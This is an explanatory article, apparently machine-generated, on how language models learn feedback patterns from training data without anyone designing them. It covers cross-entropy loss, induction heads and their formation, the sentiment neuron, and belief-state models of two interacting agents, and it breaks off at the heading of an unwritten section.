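# How language models learn feedback patterns from their training data without anyone designing them

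## Feedback in training data and how it reaches a model's weights

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, much of which records feedback, where someone asks for something, gets it, objects, and gets a different version. Code reviews, forum threads, drafts with an editor's notes and customer support transcripts follow this pattern. A model trained on such text can learn to reproduce the whole sequence, including the change after the objection, although no engineer wrote a rule for it.

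For example, a customer asks her internet provider's support desk how to restart her router. The assistant, which may be a person or a program, sends nine paragraphs on router models, indicator lights and warranty terms. She complains that this is far too long and she only wants the steps. The assistant then sends three short steps. The *intent* is what the customer wants, a working router with little reading, and her request expresses only part of it. The nine paragraphs are the *output*, the complaint is the *reaction*, and the three steps are the *revision*. The complaint also shows how much she was willing to read, which her request left out.

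A *feedback pattern* is a recurring sequence in data in which an output follows an intent, a reaction follows the output, and what comes next changes. The change need not be an improvement. If a user complains that an answer is too long, and the assistant apologises and then sends twelve paragraphs, the exchange still fits the pattern. Many examples are in *interaction logs*, which are stored records of exchanges between users or customers and a human or machine assistant.

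### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model turns everything up to that point into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. If the true token had a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit; at one quarter it is 2 bits; at 99% it is close to nothing. For one text of $S$ tokens, the average that *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) gives for ordinary next-token training is

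$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{t=1}^{S-1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the text up to position $t$ and $p$ is the model's probability for the token that follows.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. A large model has billions of them. An algorithm called *gradient descent* adjusts them during training. After each batch of text, it calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. The formula has no term for customers, complaints or helpfulness. In the router exchange, the model is trained to predict the words of the complaint in the same way as the words of the two answers.

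### Attention heads, the residual stream and circuits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector at each text position, the *residual stream*, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write one layer as two additions:

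$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Attn is the combined output of the layer's *attention heads*, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each head first scores the earlier positions for relevance by matching a "query" vector from the current position against a "key" vector from each earlier one. Then, in a separable step, it mixes the earlier positions' "value" vectors in proportion to the scores and adds the result to the current position's stream.

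Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token from the present token alone. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. In the router exchange, the complaint's key words lie several tokens back when the assistant's second reply begins, so they cannot affect such a model's prediction. In a model with attention, a head at the start of the reply can put a high score on "far too long" and write information about those words into the residual stream there, and later layers can use it to make a brief reply more probable. This is only a sketch of a possible route, and a real model may well spread the work over many heads and layers.

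If such a route exists, it is a *circuit*, a set of connected parts inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, in which the nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, or the features they represent, and the edges are the flow of information between them. A well-known example is the pair of attention heads, one of them an induction head, that continues repeated text. To show that a circuit produces a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on its parts and check whether the behaviour changes. Even then, Barez and colleagues caution, the circuit may be only a portion of what the model computes. They add that most current methods explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to trace. This limit matters for feedback patterns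 because they run across several turns of text.

### Later training and the loss mask

Training on the broad collection of text is *pretraining*. Developers then usually continue with smaller and more carefully chosen data.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to predict chosen example answers. It still uses the next-token loss, so including the router exchange in the SFT data would push the model toward the assistant's wording.

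*Preference training* uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which computes its loss directly from the probabilities of the two answers. A developer could make a pair from the router exchange, with the three steps preferred and the nine paragraphs rejected.

The *loss mask* determines which tokens of a training text count toward the loss. Pretraining typically counts all of them, while the SFT recipe in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) counts only the assistant's tokens. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one model variant trained with loss on every assistant turn and another with loss on only the final one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains on the user's turns instead, to build a simulated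 user. Masked tokens remain in the context, so a complaint can still alter the model's prediction of the reply even if the model is never trained to predict the complaint.

### What a complaint is worth in bits

Suppose one in ten customer messages in a log is a complaint about length. The assistant's next reply is short 90% of the time after such a complaint and 20% of the time after any other message. For simplicity, we can treat "short or long" as a single prediction, though in real text the choice is spread over many tokens, including each point where the reply could have stopped.

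Over the whole log, short replies make up $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$ of the total. A model whose prediction does not depend on the complaint can do no better than 27% throughout, and its average loss is

$$-0.27\log_2 0.27 - 0.73\log_2 0.73 \approx 0.84 \text{ bits.}$$

A model whose prediction does depend on the complaint can give 90% in the one case and 20% in the other. Its average loss is about 0.70 bits. The saving, about 0.14 bits per reply, is what training can reward. It is also very unevenly distributed:

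| Average loss in bits | After a complaint about length (10% of messages) | After any other message (90%) | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fixed at 27% | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Prediction depends on the complaint | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Nearly nine tenths of the saving comes from the one message in ten that is a complaint.

An improvement like this gets into the weights through gradient descent. For a two-way prediction, gradient descent pushes the model's score for "short" in proportion to the gap between what happened and what the model predicted. If the model always predicts 27%, its prediction is on average 0.63 too low after complaints and 0.07 too high after everything else. Weighted by how often each case occurs, both gaps come to 0.063 in opposite directions, so they cancel. A weight that only raises or lowers the probability of a short reply in every case therefore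 gets no net push, and a model with only such weights would stay at 27%. But a weight that carries a signal from the complaint to the reply is active only in the complaint cases, where the push runs one way. It therefore grows with repeated training steps, provided that a faint trace of the complaint was already reaching the reply, which random starting weights usually ensure.

The 0.14 bits is small compared with the total loss on a whole reply, and it matters only because the same pattern recurs in many exchanges. It is also a reward for matching the log, whatever the log contains. If the support staff had habitually answered complaints about length with even longer replies, the same loss would have rewarded a model for predicting longer replies.

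The figure also doesn't show which computation produces the saving. A detector for the phrase "too long" would produce most of it if customers nearly always used that phrase. So would an internal estimate of how much the customer wants to read. The two could have almost the same loss on this log, and their predictions would differ only on text where the wording doesn't match how much the customer wants to read, such as a complaint that the wait for an engineer was too long.

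### What "nobody designed it" means

An engineer could produce the same behaviour with a line of code that caps the next reply at fifty words whenever a message contains "too long", and anyone could later find that line in the file. A language model has no such line. People chose the data, the objective, the architecture and the mask, and gradient descent arrived at a computation that lowers the loss under those choices. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) similarly describes its Claude models as learning their own strategies during training, and acknowledges that their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

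"Undesigned" here means that nobody specified the computation, though its result may still be intended or wanted. A company that deletes every badly handled chat from its log before training changes the probabilities in the example above, perhaps deliberately, and makes a circuit that responds to complaints more useful, but it has not specified which heads should attend to which words.

### The sentiment neuron

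In an early example, from before transformers became the standard architecture, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a running summary, which here consisted of 4,096 numbers, or units. The network was trained only to predict the next byte, which in English text is roughly the next character. After a month of training and one million weight updates, it reached 1.12 bits per byte.

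The three researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the units' values. They used a penalty that favours classifiers with few active inputs, and found that the result relied on surprisingly few units. One of these tracked sentiment through the text. On a standard set of IMDB film reviews, a threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a fixed positive value, the network wrote favourable reviews. At a fixed negative value, it wrote unfavourable ones, though with some positive sentences mixed in.

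Nobody had labelled the training reviews for the network or assigned a unit to sentiment. In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced the work, the OpenAI team said it was "very surprised" by the result. Radford and colleagues had picked Amazon reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment, and they note that a network trained on novels could not be expected to learn the sentiment of a review so exactly. But they had not chosen the form that representation took. They called the reason an open question and guessed, consistent with the arithmetic above, that sentiment is such a large part of a review that tracking it probably helps a great deal in predicting the text.

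Later work found that information about sentiment was spread widely through the network, and that the unit was just one convenient place to read it. Radford and colleagues had suggested that the unit held almost all of this information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained the network again and also found a strongly predictive unit, with its sign reversed. Then, using the original network's weights, they deleted the original unit and refitted the classifier. Accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, and fell by only half a point on IMDB. A classifier using the unit alone scored 88.52% on the Stanford sentences, and most classifiers built on 100 randomly chosen units did better.

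Their test removed the unit from the classifier's inputs but not from the network while it generated text, so it doesn't contradict the steering result. It does show that an interpretable unit can easily be mistaken for the whole mechanism. Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the classifier's apparent grasp of opinion depended largely on the last words of a text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence lowered its accuracy to 52.17%, close to chance.

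A product review also contains only a reaction, not the seller's answer or any change to the product. The sentiment neuron is therefore an example of a model learning structure nobody designed, but not of a circuit that handles a complete feedback pattern.

### Three views of what does the work

According to the *prediction view*, a model must keep track of the parties to an exchange to predict records of feedback well, and this tracking lets it reproduce the pattern. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) develops this account for transformers and pairs of interacting agents. According to the *copying view*, the model mostly reuses the surface form of what is already in its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models were more likely to repeat a failed command once the command and its error message were in the transcript. According to the *comparison view*, the decisive step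 is later preference training, which compares good answers with bad ones. The main study here is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which examines how models detect tampering with their internal activations.

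## How repeated text produces a copying circuit

If a support transcript has given an agent's name as "Priya Nair", "Nair" will probably follow the next "Priya". A model that can use the earlier occurrence will predict the surname with lower loss than one that can't. Transformers trained on ordinary text develop a circuit that does this, usually early in training. It is the best-documented case of a regularity in data producing a computation that nobody specified. Proponents of the prediction, copying and comparison views all accept it, but they disagree about how much of a model's response to feedback such circuits can explain.

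### Matching and copying

The circuit uses attention heads in two layers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses the string A 0 B 1 A, in which each letter is followed by its label. The model must supply the label for the final A, which is 0.

In the earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one just before it, and writes what it finds there into the current position's residual stream:

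| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | 0 | B | 1 | A |
| Added by the previous-token head | – | "after A" | "after 0" | "after B" | "after 1" |

In the later layer, an *induction head* does the matching and copying. The current token at position 5 is A, so the head's query in effect searches for positions marked "after A". Position 2 has that mark, so the head puts most of its attention there and copies the token, 0, into the stream at position 5. This makes 0 more probable as the next token. Without the previous-token head, nothing at position 2 would connect the 0 with the A before it, and the search would fail.

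The same operation works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Researchers test for it by giving a model a sequence of random tokens twice and measuring how much attention a head in the second copy gives to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. This *prefix-matching score* is near 1 for a strong induction head. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the loss on a random token is about 15.6 bits on its first appearance, and copying could reduce it to almost zero in the repeat. Copying helps less in normal text, where grammar and subject matter already make many tokens predictable.

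An induction head copies whatever followed the same text earlier, even if that was a command that failed. This is why the copying view links induction heads to repeated failed commands.

### Why the heads appear suddenly

Elhage and colleagues described induction circuits in 2021. Olsson and colleagues (2022) then followed the circuits through training and, as Singh and colleagues recount, found that they emerge at around the same time as the loss falls abruptly. At about the same point, the models got better at *in-context learning*, which means using information in the prompt to improve at a task without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the main source of this ability.

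Chan and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the data by training models to label images from a few labelled examples in the context. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, report that in-context learning was favoured when similar items came in clusters, items within a class varied, and class memberships changed. These properties also made the models less likely to store the answers in their weights. The models were strong at both in-context learning and storage only when a few labels were very common and many were rare. Support transcripts clearly have the clustering, because the words for one customer's problem recur throughout her chat and may be rare elsewhere.

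Singh and colleagues wanted to know why the heads appear so abruptly. They trained small two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences of two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a character to label. They reassigned the labels for every sequence, so memorising them didn't help. Accuracy first stalled at about 50%, while the models guessed between the two labels in the context, then rose quickly to 99.99%.

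To find out what had held the models back, the researchers "clamped" parts of the circuit. They supplied the finished output of one part from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. Three parts turned out to matter:

- attending to the previous token and carrying it forward
- matching the query to the right key
- copying the label to the output

When the whole matching operation was already in place, the model's learning curve for copying was smooth. When the previous-token and copying parts were in place, its curve for matching was almost as smooth. The sudden drop came from having to learn all three parts together.

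A simplified version of their toy model, with one number for each part, shows why. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, each with a final value of 1. The circuit works only as well as their product:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \text{push on } a = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all at 0.01, the push on $a$ is about 0.0001. If $b$ and $c$ were already at 1, it would be about 0.99, nearly ten thousand times as large. So the loss hardly moves for a long time, even though the complete circuit would lower it by the same amount throughout training. Once the parts have grown a little, each makes the others grow faster. A circuit that needs several parts may therefore have no measurable benefit for much of its training.

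Singh and colleagues also delayed particular parts of the circuit by changing the data. Using more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the complete circuit.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derive part of this process mathematically. Their model also has two attention layers and learns to label an item using a list of item-label pairs. They start all its weights at zero and assume, roughly, that no direction in the space of items, labels or positions is special. They prove that, under these conditions, the weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training, however large the model is.

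In their experiments, only three of the 19 quantities grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one matches the query to the right label, and one outputs that label. When the researchers let only those three change, the induction head formed slightly sooner than before. They also prove that, in this reduced version, the three always emerge in the same order and the total time grows with the square of the context length. The result shows that gradient descent can produce an induction head from a starting point that contains no trace of one. It doesn't predict when the heads will form in a working language model, because the architecture they studied is much simpler.

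### When the heads form, and whether they form at all

For natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found a simple rule for the timing. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on up to a billion tokens of web text, and also examined existing Pythia models, a public series whose developers saved many intermediate versions, of up to 7 billion parameters. If $B$ is the number of sequences in each training batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence, the heads begin to form after roughly

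$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

weight updates. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With batches of 512 it is fewer than 800 updates but about 400 million tokens, because each update uses so much more text. When they converted the rule to tokens, its predictions correlated with the observed starting points at 0.986. Model size had no significant effect.

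Under this rule, the heads form after fewer updates when contexts are longer, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' proof they form later. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic study. They suggest that a longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in natural text it also supplies more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs, and those two effects seem to outweigh the added difficulty.

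They then varied repetition on its own by choosing web text with different proportions of chunks that contained a repeated *bigram*, a pair of adjacent tokens. With more repetition, the heads' scores rose more steeply but did not start rising at a significantly different point. No heads formed when only 30% of chunks contained a repeated bigram, or when the context window was 16 tokens or fewer.

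To find where this threshold lies, the researchers generated text from the bigram statistics of web text and controlled two properties of it. *Frequency* is the share of positions at which a token reappears after an earlier occurrence with a known follower. *Reliability* is how often the same follower then comes again. Across 60 combinations, a fairly clear boundary separated the models that formed induction heads from those that did not:

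$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The fitted boundary is at a reliability of about 37% when the frequency is 10%, and about 89% when the frequency is 1%. Reliability matters more than the number of repetitions. Heads formed when 10% of positions offered a chance to copy and the copy was right 30% of the time, slightly below the fitted boundary. They did not form when 30% of positions offered a chance and the copy was right 10% of the time, although both texts contained the same number of repeated bigrams.

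Frequent, reliable repetition was not always enough to form the circuit. In another experiment, the researchers used fully synthetic data in which each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the repetitions they imposed. The prefix-matching score showed no heads even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, though other measures showed some partial copying. Near the threshold, heads formed only when the text also had a skewed word distribution and groups of words that behaved alike. Aoyama and colleagues found that more repetition makes the circuit grow faster above the threshold, but that the circuit doesn't form below it in the training they ran.

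### Corrupting parallel structures in the text

Models can also pick up broader regularities in their context than literal repetition. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied *parallel structures*, which are pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. In their example, a passage on child health mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". The earlier phrase gives a model good reason to expect a year in the later one, though not the same year. A transcript with two complaints about length, each followed by a shorter reply, might well contain a parallel structure too.

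To find such pairs, the researchers gave a trained GPT-2 model one small weight update on the earlier phrases in a passage and measured how much better it then predicted the last token of a later phrase. A large improvement suggested that the phrases shared a pattern. In the highest-scoring pairs, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They then continued training GPT-2 models of 117 million to about 1.5 billion parameters on the corrupted text. As controls, they trained other copies on clean text and on text with the same number of tokens replaced at random positions.

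Nine tasks measured in-context learning, with between 64 and 128 worked examples in each prompt. Some were linguistic, such as turning "fly" into "flew", and others symbolic, such as copying a string. The 345-million-parameter model scored 34.8 percentage points above chance after more training on clean text and 34.9 after random corruption, but only 16.7 when the researchers had corrupted the parallel structures. Averaged over model sizes, accuracy fell as follows, relative to clean training:

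| What the researchers corrupted | Relative fall in in-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text, outside parallel structures | 17.5% |
| Parallel structures, leaving repeated word sequences intact | 37.9% |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% |

The models trained on text with corrupted parallel structures lost much of their ability to pick up a task from the prompt, but they had not simply become worse at the tasks themselves. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, they did about as well as the models trained on randomly corrupted text (53.9% against 54.0% for the 345-million-parameter model).

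The 37.9% figure suggests that literal repetition does not explain all in-context learning. Even copying accuracy fell by 81.8% in that condition, although the text still contained all its repeated word sequences. Learning from looser parallels seems to have also helped the models copy exact sequences.

However, Chen, Zhao and colleagues began with models that were already capable of in-context learning, and chose random replacement partly because it would make the models unlearn it. Their experiment shows that a change in data can remove in-context learning, but it is weaker evidence that a new model trained without parallel structures would never acquire it. They also didn't measure induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change in data affected behaviour through that circuit.

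### Tracing the heads to particular training samples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did examine the circuit. They estimated how much each training sample strengthened a chosen attention head, then retrained the model with those samples removed or duplicated. The estimate is an *influence function*, a statistical approximation of what would change if one sample counted slightly more in training:

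$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}(z)^{\top}\;\hat{H}^{-1}\;\nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

$z$ is a training sample, $\theta_h$ is the weights of the chosen head, and $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the ordinary next-token loss. The function $f$ measures how strongly the head promotes the correct copied token on artificial repeated sequences. The gradient of $f$ is the direction in weight space that most improves copying. The negative gradient of the loss is the direction in which learning from $z$ would push the weights. The matrix $\hat{H}$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse reduces the influence of directions where a small step would raise the loss a lot. A sample gets a high positive score when learning from it would move the head towards better copying.

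They applied this to Pythia models of 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For each model, they scored every sample in the part of training in which the heads form. The 14-million-parameter model had 1,024,000 such samples, and they selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. In one set of runs, they deleted the selected samples by blocking their effect on the weights. In another, they inserted extra copies. They describe the selection as at most 10% of the samples, but it was closer to 12% for duplication in the largest model.

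Deleting the selected samples delayed or weakened the growth of induction heads, and duplicating them made it start earlier. Deleting or inserting the same number of random samples had little effect. The method also worked for previous-token heads.

Many of the high-scoring samples look like poor training text: XML files with long repeated strings, LaTeX, program code, database rows, and one sequence of "Aczg" repeated over and over. Repeated bigrams and trigrams don't fully explain the samples' effect, because a control set matched on these and other properties had a weaker effect.

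The researchers also generated useful samples synthetically. They took the 2,000 top samples for the smallest model and had another language model extract their patterns and write programs that generated more text of the same form. When they added this text to the training data of all four models, induction scores at the end of the training interval were 9.8% to 15.8% higher than without it.

### Speed of formation and final outcome

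Deleting or duplicating the selected samples changed how soon the heads formed, but the models still developed them and eventually reached similar scores. Chen, Luo and Pan describe the heads' eventual formation as a "collective property" of the training distribution.

Their other tests agree with this. The top tenth of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, and they were spread evenly through training, with no burst just before the heads appeared. High-scoring samples from earlier or later in training worked as replacements for those in the critical window. When the researchers blocked a random 95% of the samples in the window, the induction score still rose. The heads seem to appear abruptly because the effects of their parts multiply together, as in Singh and colleagues' toy model, while the data steadily promote their formation.

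This can be consistent with the threshold that Aoyama and colleagues found. Natural text contains so many repeated patterns that removing a tenth of the samples, even the most useful tenth, probably leaves the repetition rate above the threshold. Aoyama and colleagues changed the repetition rate of the whole training text, which could take it below the threshold.

A dataset can make a circuit form earlier without being necessary for it to form, which matters for any claim that the dataset gave a model that circuit. Suppose a company adds a million support chats to its training data, and a circuit that responds to complaints appears earlier than it otherwise would. The model might still have formed the same circuit later from forum threads and code reviews. To show that the chats were necessary, the company would have to train a comparable model without them for long enough to rule out a delay.

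A change in one head can also differ from the change in the model's overall ability to copy. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 after an intervention, while the scores of other heads rose. A researcher who tracked only that head would have concluded that the model had lost much of its ability to copy.

### A visible circuit may do little of the work

Chen, Luo and Pan also report that in-context learning improved when they strengthened the induction heads and worsened when they suppressed them. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss on the 500th token of a text and the average loss on the first 50 tokens. They call this result causal evidence for Olsson and colleagues' proposal but acknowledge possible hidden confounders. The most obvious is that highly repetitive samples could teach a model other ways of using earlier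 text along with induction heads.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, give a stronger reason for caution. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, either on natural text alone or with short copying exercises mixed in, and kept the amount of computation equal. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, an exercise preceded half of the natural samples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end.

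The exercises reliably increased the activity of induction heads but did not consistently make the models better at learning from examples. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best 1-billion-parameter model trained with exercises averaged 24.3, compared with 24.2 for the model trained on natural text alone. On simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the natural-text model did best at that size.

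Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer, which reduced in-context learning more than removing random heads did. The largest relative drop was in the models trained on natural text alone, even though their induction heads had been less active. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text had produced a more concentrated circuit that the models depended on, while the exercises had produced many redundant copying heads.

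Redundancy makes such removal tests hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues found that removing the strongest induction head from their small models lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker heads together could replace it. Accuracy was also about 98% when they kept that head and removed all the others in its layer. A small drop after removal can mean that a head does little, or that other heads do the same job. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to remove heads in groups and also test them alone.

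Sabry and Belz also tried exercises in which the second copy ran backwards, so that A B C was followed by C B A. Heads for backward copying barely appeared at any model size, so training directly on a pattern isn't always enough for a model to learn it easily. One plausible reason is that a transformer processes each position using only the text up to that point. When it processes the B in A B C, it hasn't seen the C yet, so it can't mark that position as "before C" for a later head to find.

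## The view that predicting feedback makes a model reproduce it

A copying circuit can predict "Nair" after "Priya" by copying what followed the last "Priya", but the reply that follows a complaint is often new to the transcript. When the customer objects to nine paragraphs about her router, the assistant replies with three short steps that appear nowhere earlier in the chat. To give those steps a high probability, a model has to estimate what the customer wants and how this assistant responds to objections. According to the prediction view, training for low loss is enough to produce these estimates. The model then needs nothing more to reproduce the pattern, because it writes by sampling from its own predictions. If it gives a short reply a 90% probability after a complaint about length, it will send a short reply about 90% of the time when it takes the assistant's turn.

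### Why a good predictor must use the conversation

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, give the general argument. The expected loss on a text of $L$ tokens is a sum with one term per position, and each term has a floor:

$$\langle\mathcal{L}\rangle=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}c_\ell,\qquad c_\ell\;\ge\;h_\ell=-\langle\log Q(x_\ell\mid x_{1:\ell-1})\rangle$$

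$Q$ is the true distribution of the data, and $c_\ell$ is the model's average loss at position $\ell$. The floor $h_\ell$ is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor given all the earlier tokens. Extra information cannot raise that uncertainty on average, so $h_\ell$ never rises with $\ell$ if the statistics of the data don't change with position. A model that reaches the minimum loss has $c_\ell=h_\ell$ at every position, so its predictions must improve with context whenever the context is informative.

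Riechers and colleagues checked this on small artificial sources for which they could calculate $h_\ell$ exactly. With a biased coin, earlier tosses don't help predict the next one. With a source that never emits two 1s in a row, one token of context gives all the available benefit. With a source that always puts an even number of 1s between two 0s, uncertainty falls more slowly as context grows, because a reader who starts in the middle of a run can't tell whether the count so far is odd or even. During training, the transformers' loss at each position converged to the calculated curve.

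The argument applies to data like the training data and to a model that has minimised its loss, which real models don't fully do. The experiments on repeated text showed that a model can fail to form an induction head even when copying would lower its loss a little. So the argument establishes that tracking a conversation lowers the loss, but predicting a rare feedback pattern may lower it too little for the model to learn the pattern.

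### Belief states

A perfect predictor can treat two histories as the same if they imply the same probabilities for everything that could follow, so it doesn't have to store every word. Riechers and colleagues call a group of such histories a *predictive state*, and they point out that remembering only the probabilities of the next token is not enough. For example, two assistants may both answer a complaint with "I'm sorry", but one then gives three steps and the other writes twelve paragraphs. A model that kept only its probabilities for the next token would lose information it needs a sentence later.

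When the data come from a source with hidden states, the natural summary is a *belief state*, the probability distribution over those hidden states given everything observed so far. Suppose that 30% of customers want brevity and the rest want a full explanation. After a long answer, 60% of the first group complain about length and 5% of the second. A complaint then raises the probability that this customer wants brevity to

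$$\frac{0.3\times0.6}{0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.05}\approx 84\%.$$

The assistant has a hidden state too. Let half of all assistants adapt to complaints and half follow a script. Everyone opens with a long answer. After a complaint, an assistant who adapts sends a short reply 90% of the time, and one who follows a script does so 20% of the time. If the second reply is long as well, the beliefs develop like this:

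| Transcript so far | Customer wants brevity | Assistant adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Request and long answer | 30% | 50% |
| Then a complaint about length | 84% | 50% |
| Then another long answer | 84% | 11% |

Each message changes only the belief about its sender. The second long answer reveals a good deal about the assistant but nothing new about the customer, because the assistant knew her wishes only from her complaint, which is already in the transcript. Two separate numbers are therefore enough for perfect prediction in this example.

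### From two agents to one hidden Markov model

*Beliefs in feedback* turns this into a general theory. It describes each party as a *transducer*, a machine that takes an input, emits an output and updates a hidden memory, all with fixed probabilities. For an agent $T$,

$$T^{(y|x)}_{r\to r'}=\Pr(\text{output } y \text{ and next state } r' \mid \text{input } x \text{ and state } r).$$

$T$ and a second agent, $U$, each take the other's outputs as their inputs. An observer sees both agents' outputs but not their memories.

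The researchers first prove that one *hidden Markov model*, a source that moves between hidden states and emits visible symbols on the way, generates the whole exchange. Its hidden state has three parts: $T$'s memory, $U$'s memory, and $U$'s pending action. The pending action belongs there because $U$ has already chosen it at the end of a step, while $T$ responds to it only in the next one. For each visible pair of actions, the matrix that updates the joint state splits into one piece for each agent:

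$$\hat V^{(xy)}=\hat T^{(y|x)}\otimes\hat{\mathcal U}^{(x|y)}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the tensor product, which has one entry for each pair of entries, one from the left and one from the right. $\hat{\mathcal U}$ is $U$'s matrix with the pending action built in.

To update a belief state, an observer applies the matrix and divides by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one. If the old belief is a product of a belief $\eta^R$ about $T$ and a belief $\eta^{S,X}$ about $U$, both operations split in the same way:

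$$\eta^R\otimes\eta^{S,X}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\hat T\,\eta^R}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat T\,\eta^R}\otimes\frac{\hat{\mathcal U}\,\eta^{S,X}}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat{\mathcal U}\,\eta^{S,X}}$$

The result is again a product, so beliefs about the two agents that start out independent stay independent however long the agents talk, even though each agent's behaviour depends on the other's. The table shows a specific case of this.

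### Counting dimensions

Keeping the beliefs separate saves space. Take an agent $T$ with 3 hidden states, and an agent $U$ with 2 hidden states and 2 possible actions. The joint model has $3\times2\times2=12$ hidden states. A distribution over 12 states takes 11 numbers, since the last probability follows from the others. With separate beliefs, the observer needs 2 numbers for the 3 states of $T$ and 3 numbers for the $2\times2$ combinations of $U$'s memory and pending action, or 5 in all:

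$$D_{\text{joint}}=3\cdot2\cdot2-1=11,\qquad D_{\text{factored}}=(3-1)+(2\cdot2-1)=5$$

The gap widens quickly with more agents. *Beliefs in feedback* also considers a version of the game of telephone, in which a hub passes each agent's output on to the next agent. When every agent has three states and three actions, the joint description of $N$ agents needs $9^N-1$ dimensions and the factored one needs $8N$. For five agents, the joint description needs 59,048 dimensions and the factored one needs 40. A transformer's residual stream has a fixed width, which strongly favors the factored form if training can find it.

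None of this requires that two agents exist. Another theorem in the paper proves that a feedback loop between two transducers can generate *any* joint process. The proof relies on the chain rule of probability:

$$p(x_{1:L},y_{1:L})=\prod_{t}p(y_t\mid\text{past})\;p(x_t\mid y_t,\text{past})$$

Assigning the first factor to one transducer and the second to the other turns the process into a loop. The same split works on the odd and even words of a novel, but each of the two "agents" taking turns would have to store most of the story in memory. The theorem therefore can't show that a transcript has two parties, let alone that a model represents them. The factored description is useful only when each agent is simple on its own, as a customer with a few stable preferences might be. The same process can also have several factored descriptions, and the paper leaves open which one a transformer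 would learn.

### Beliefs inside small transformers

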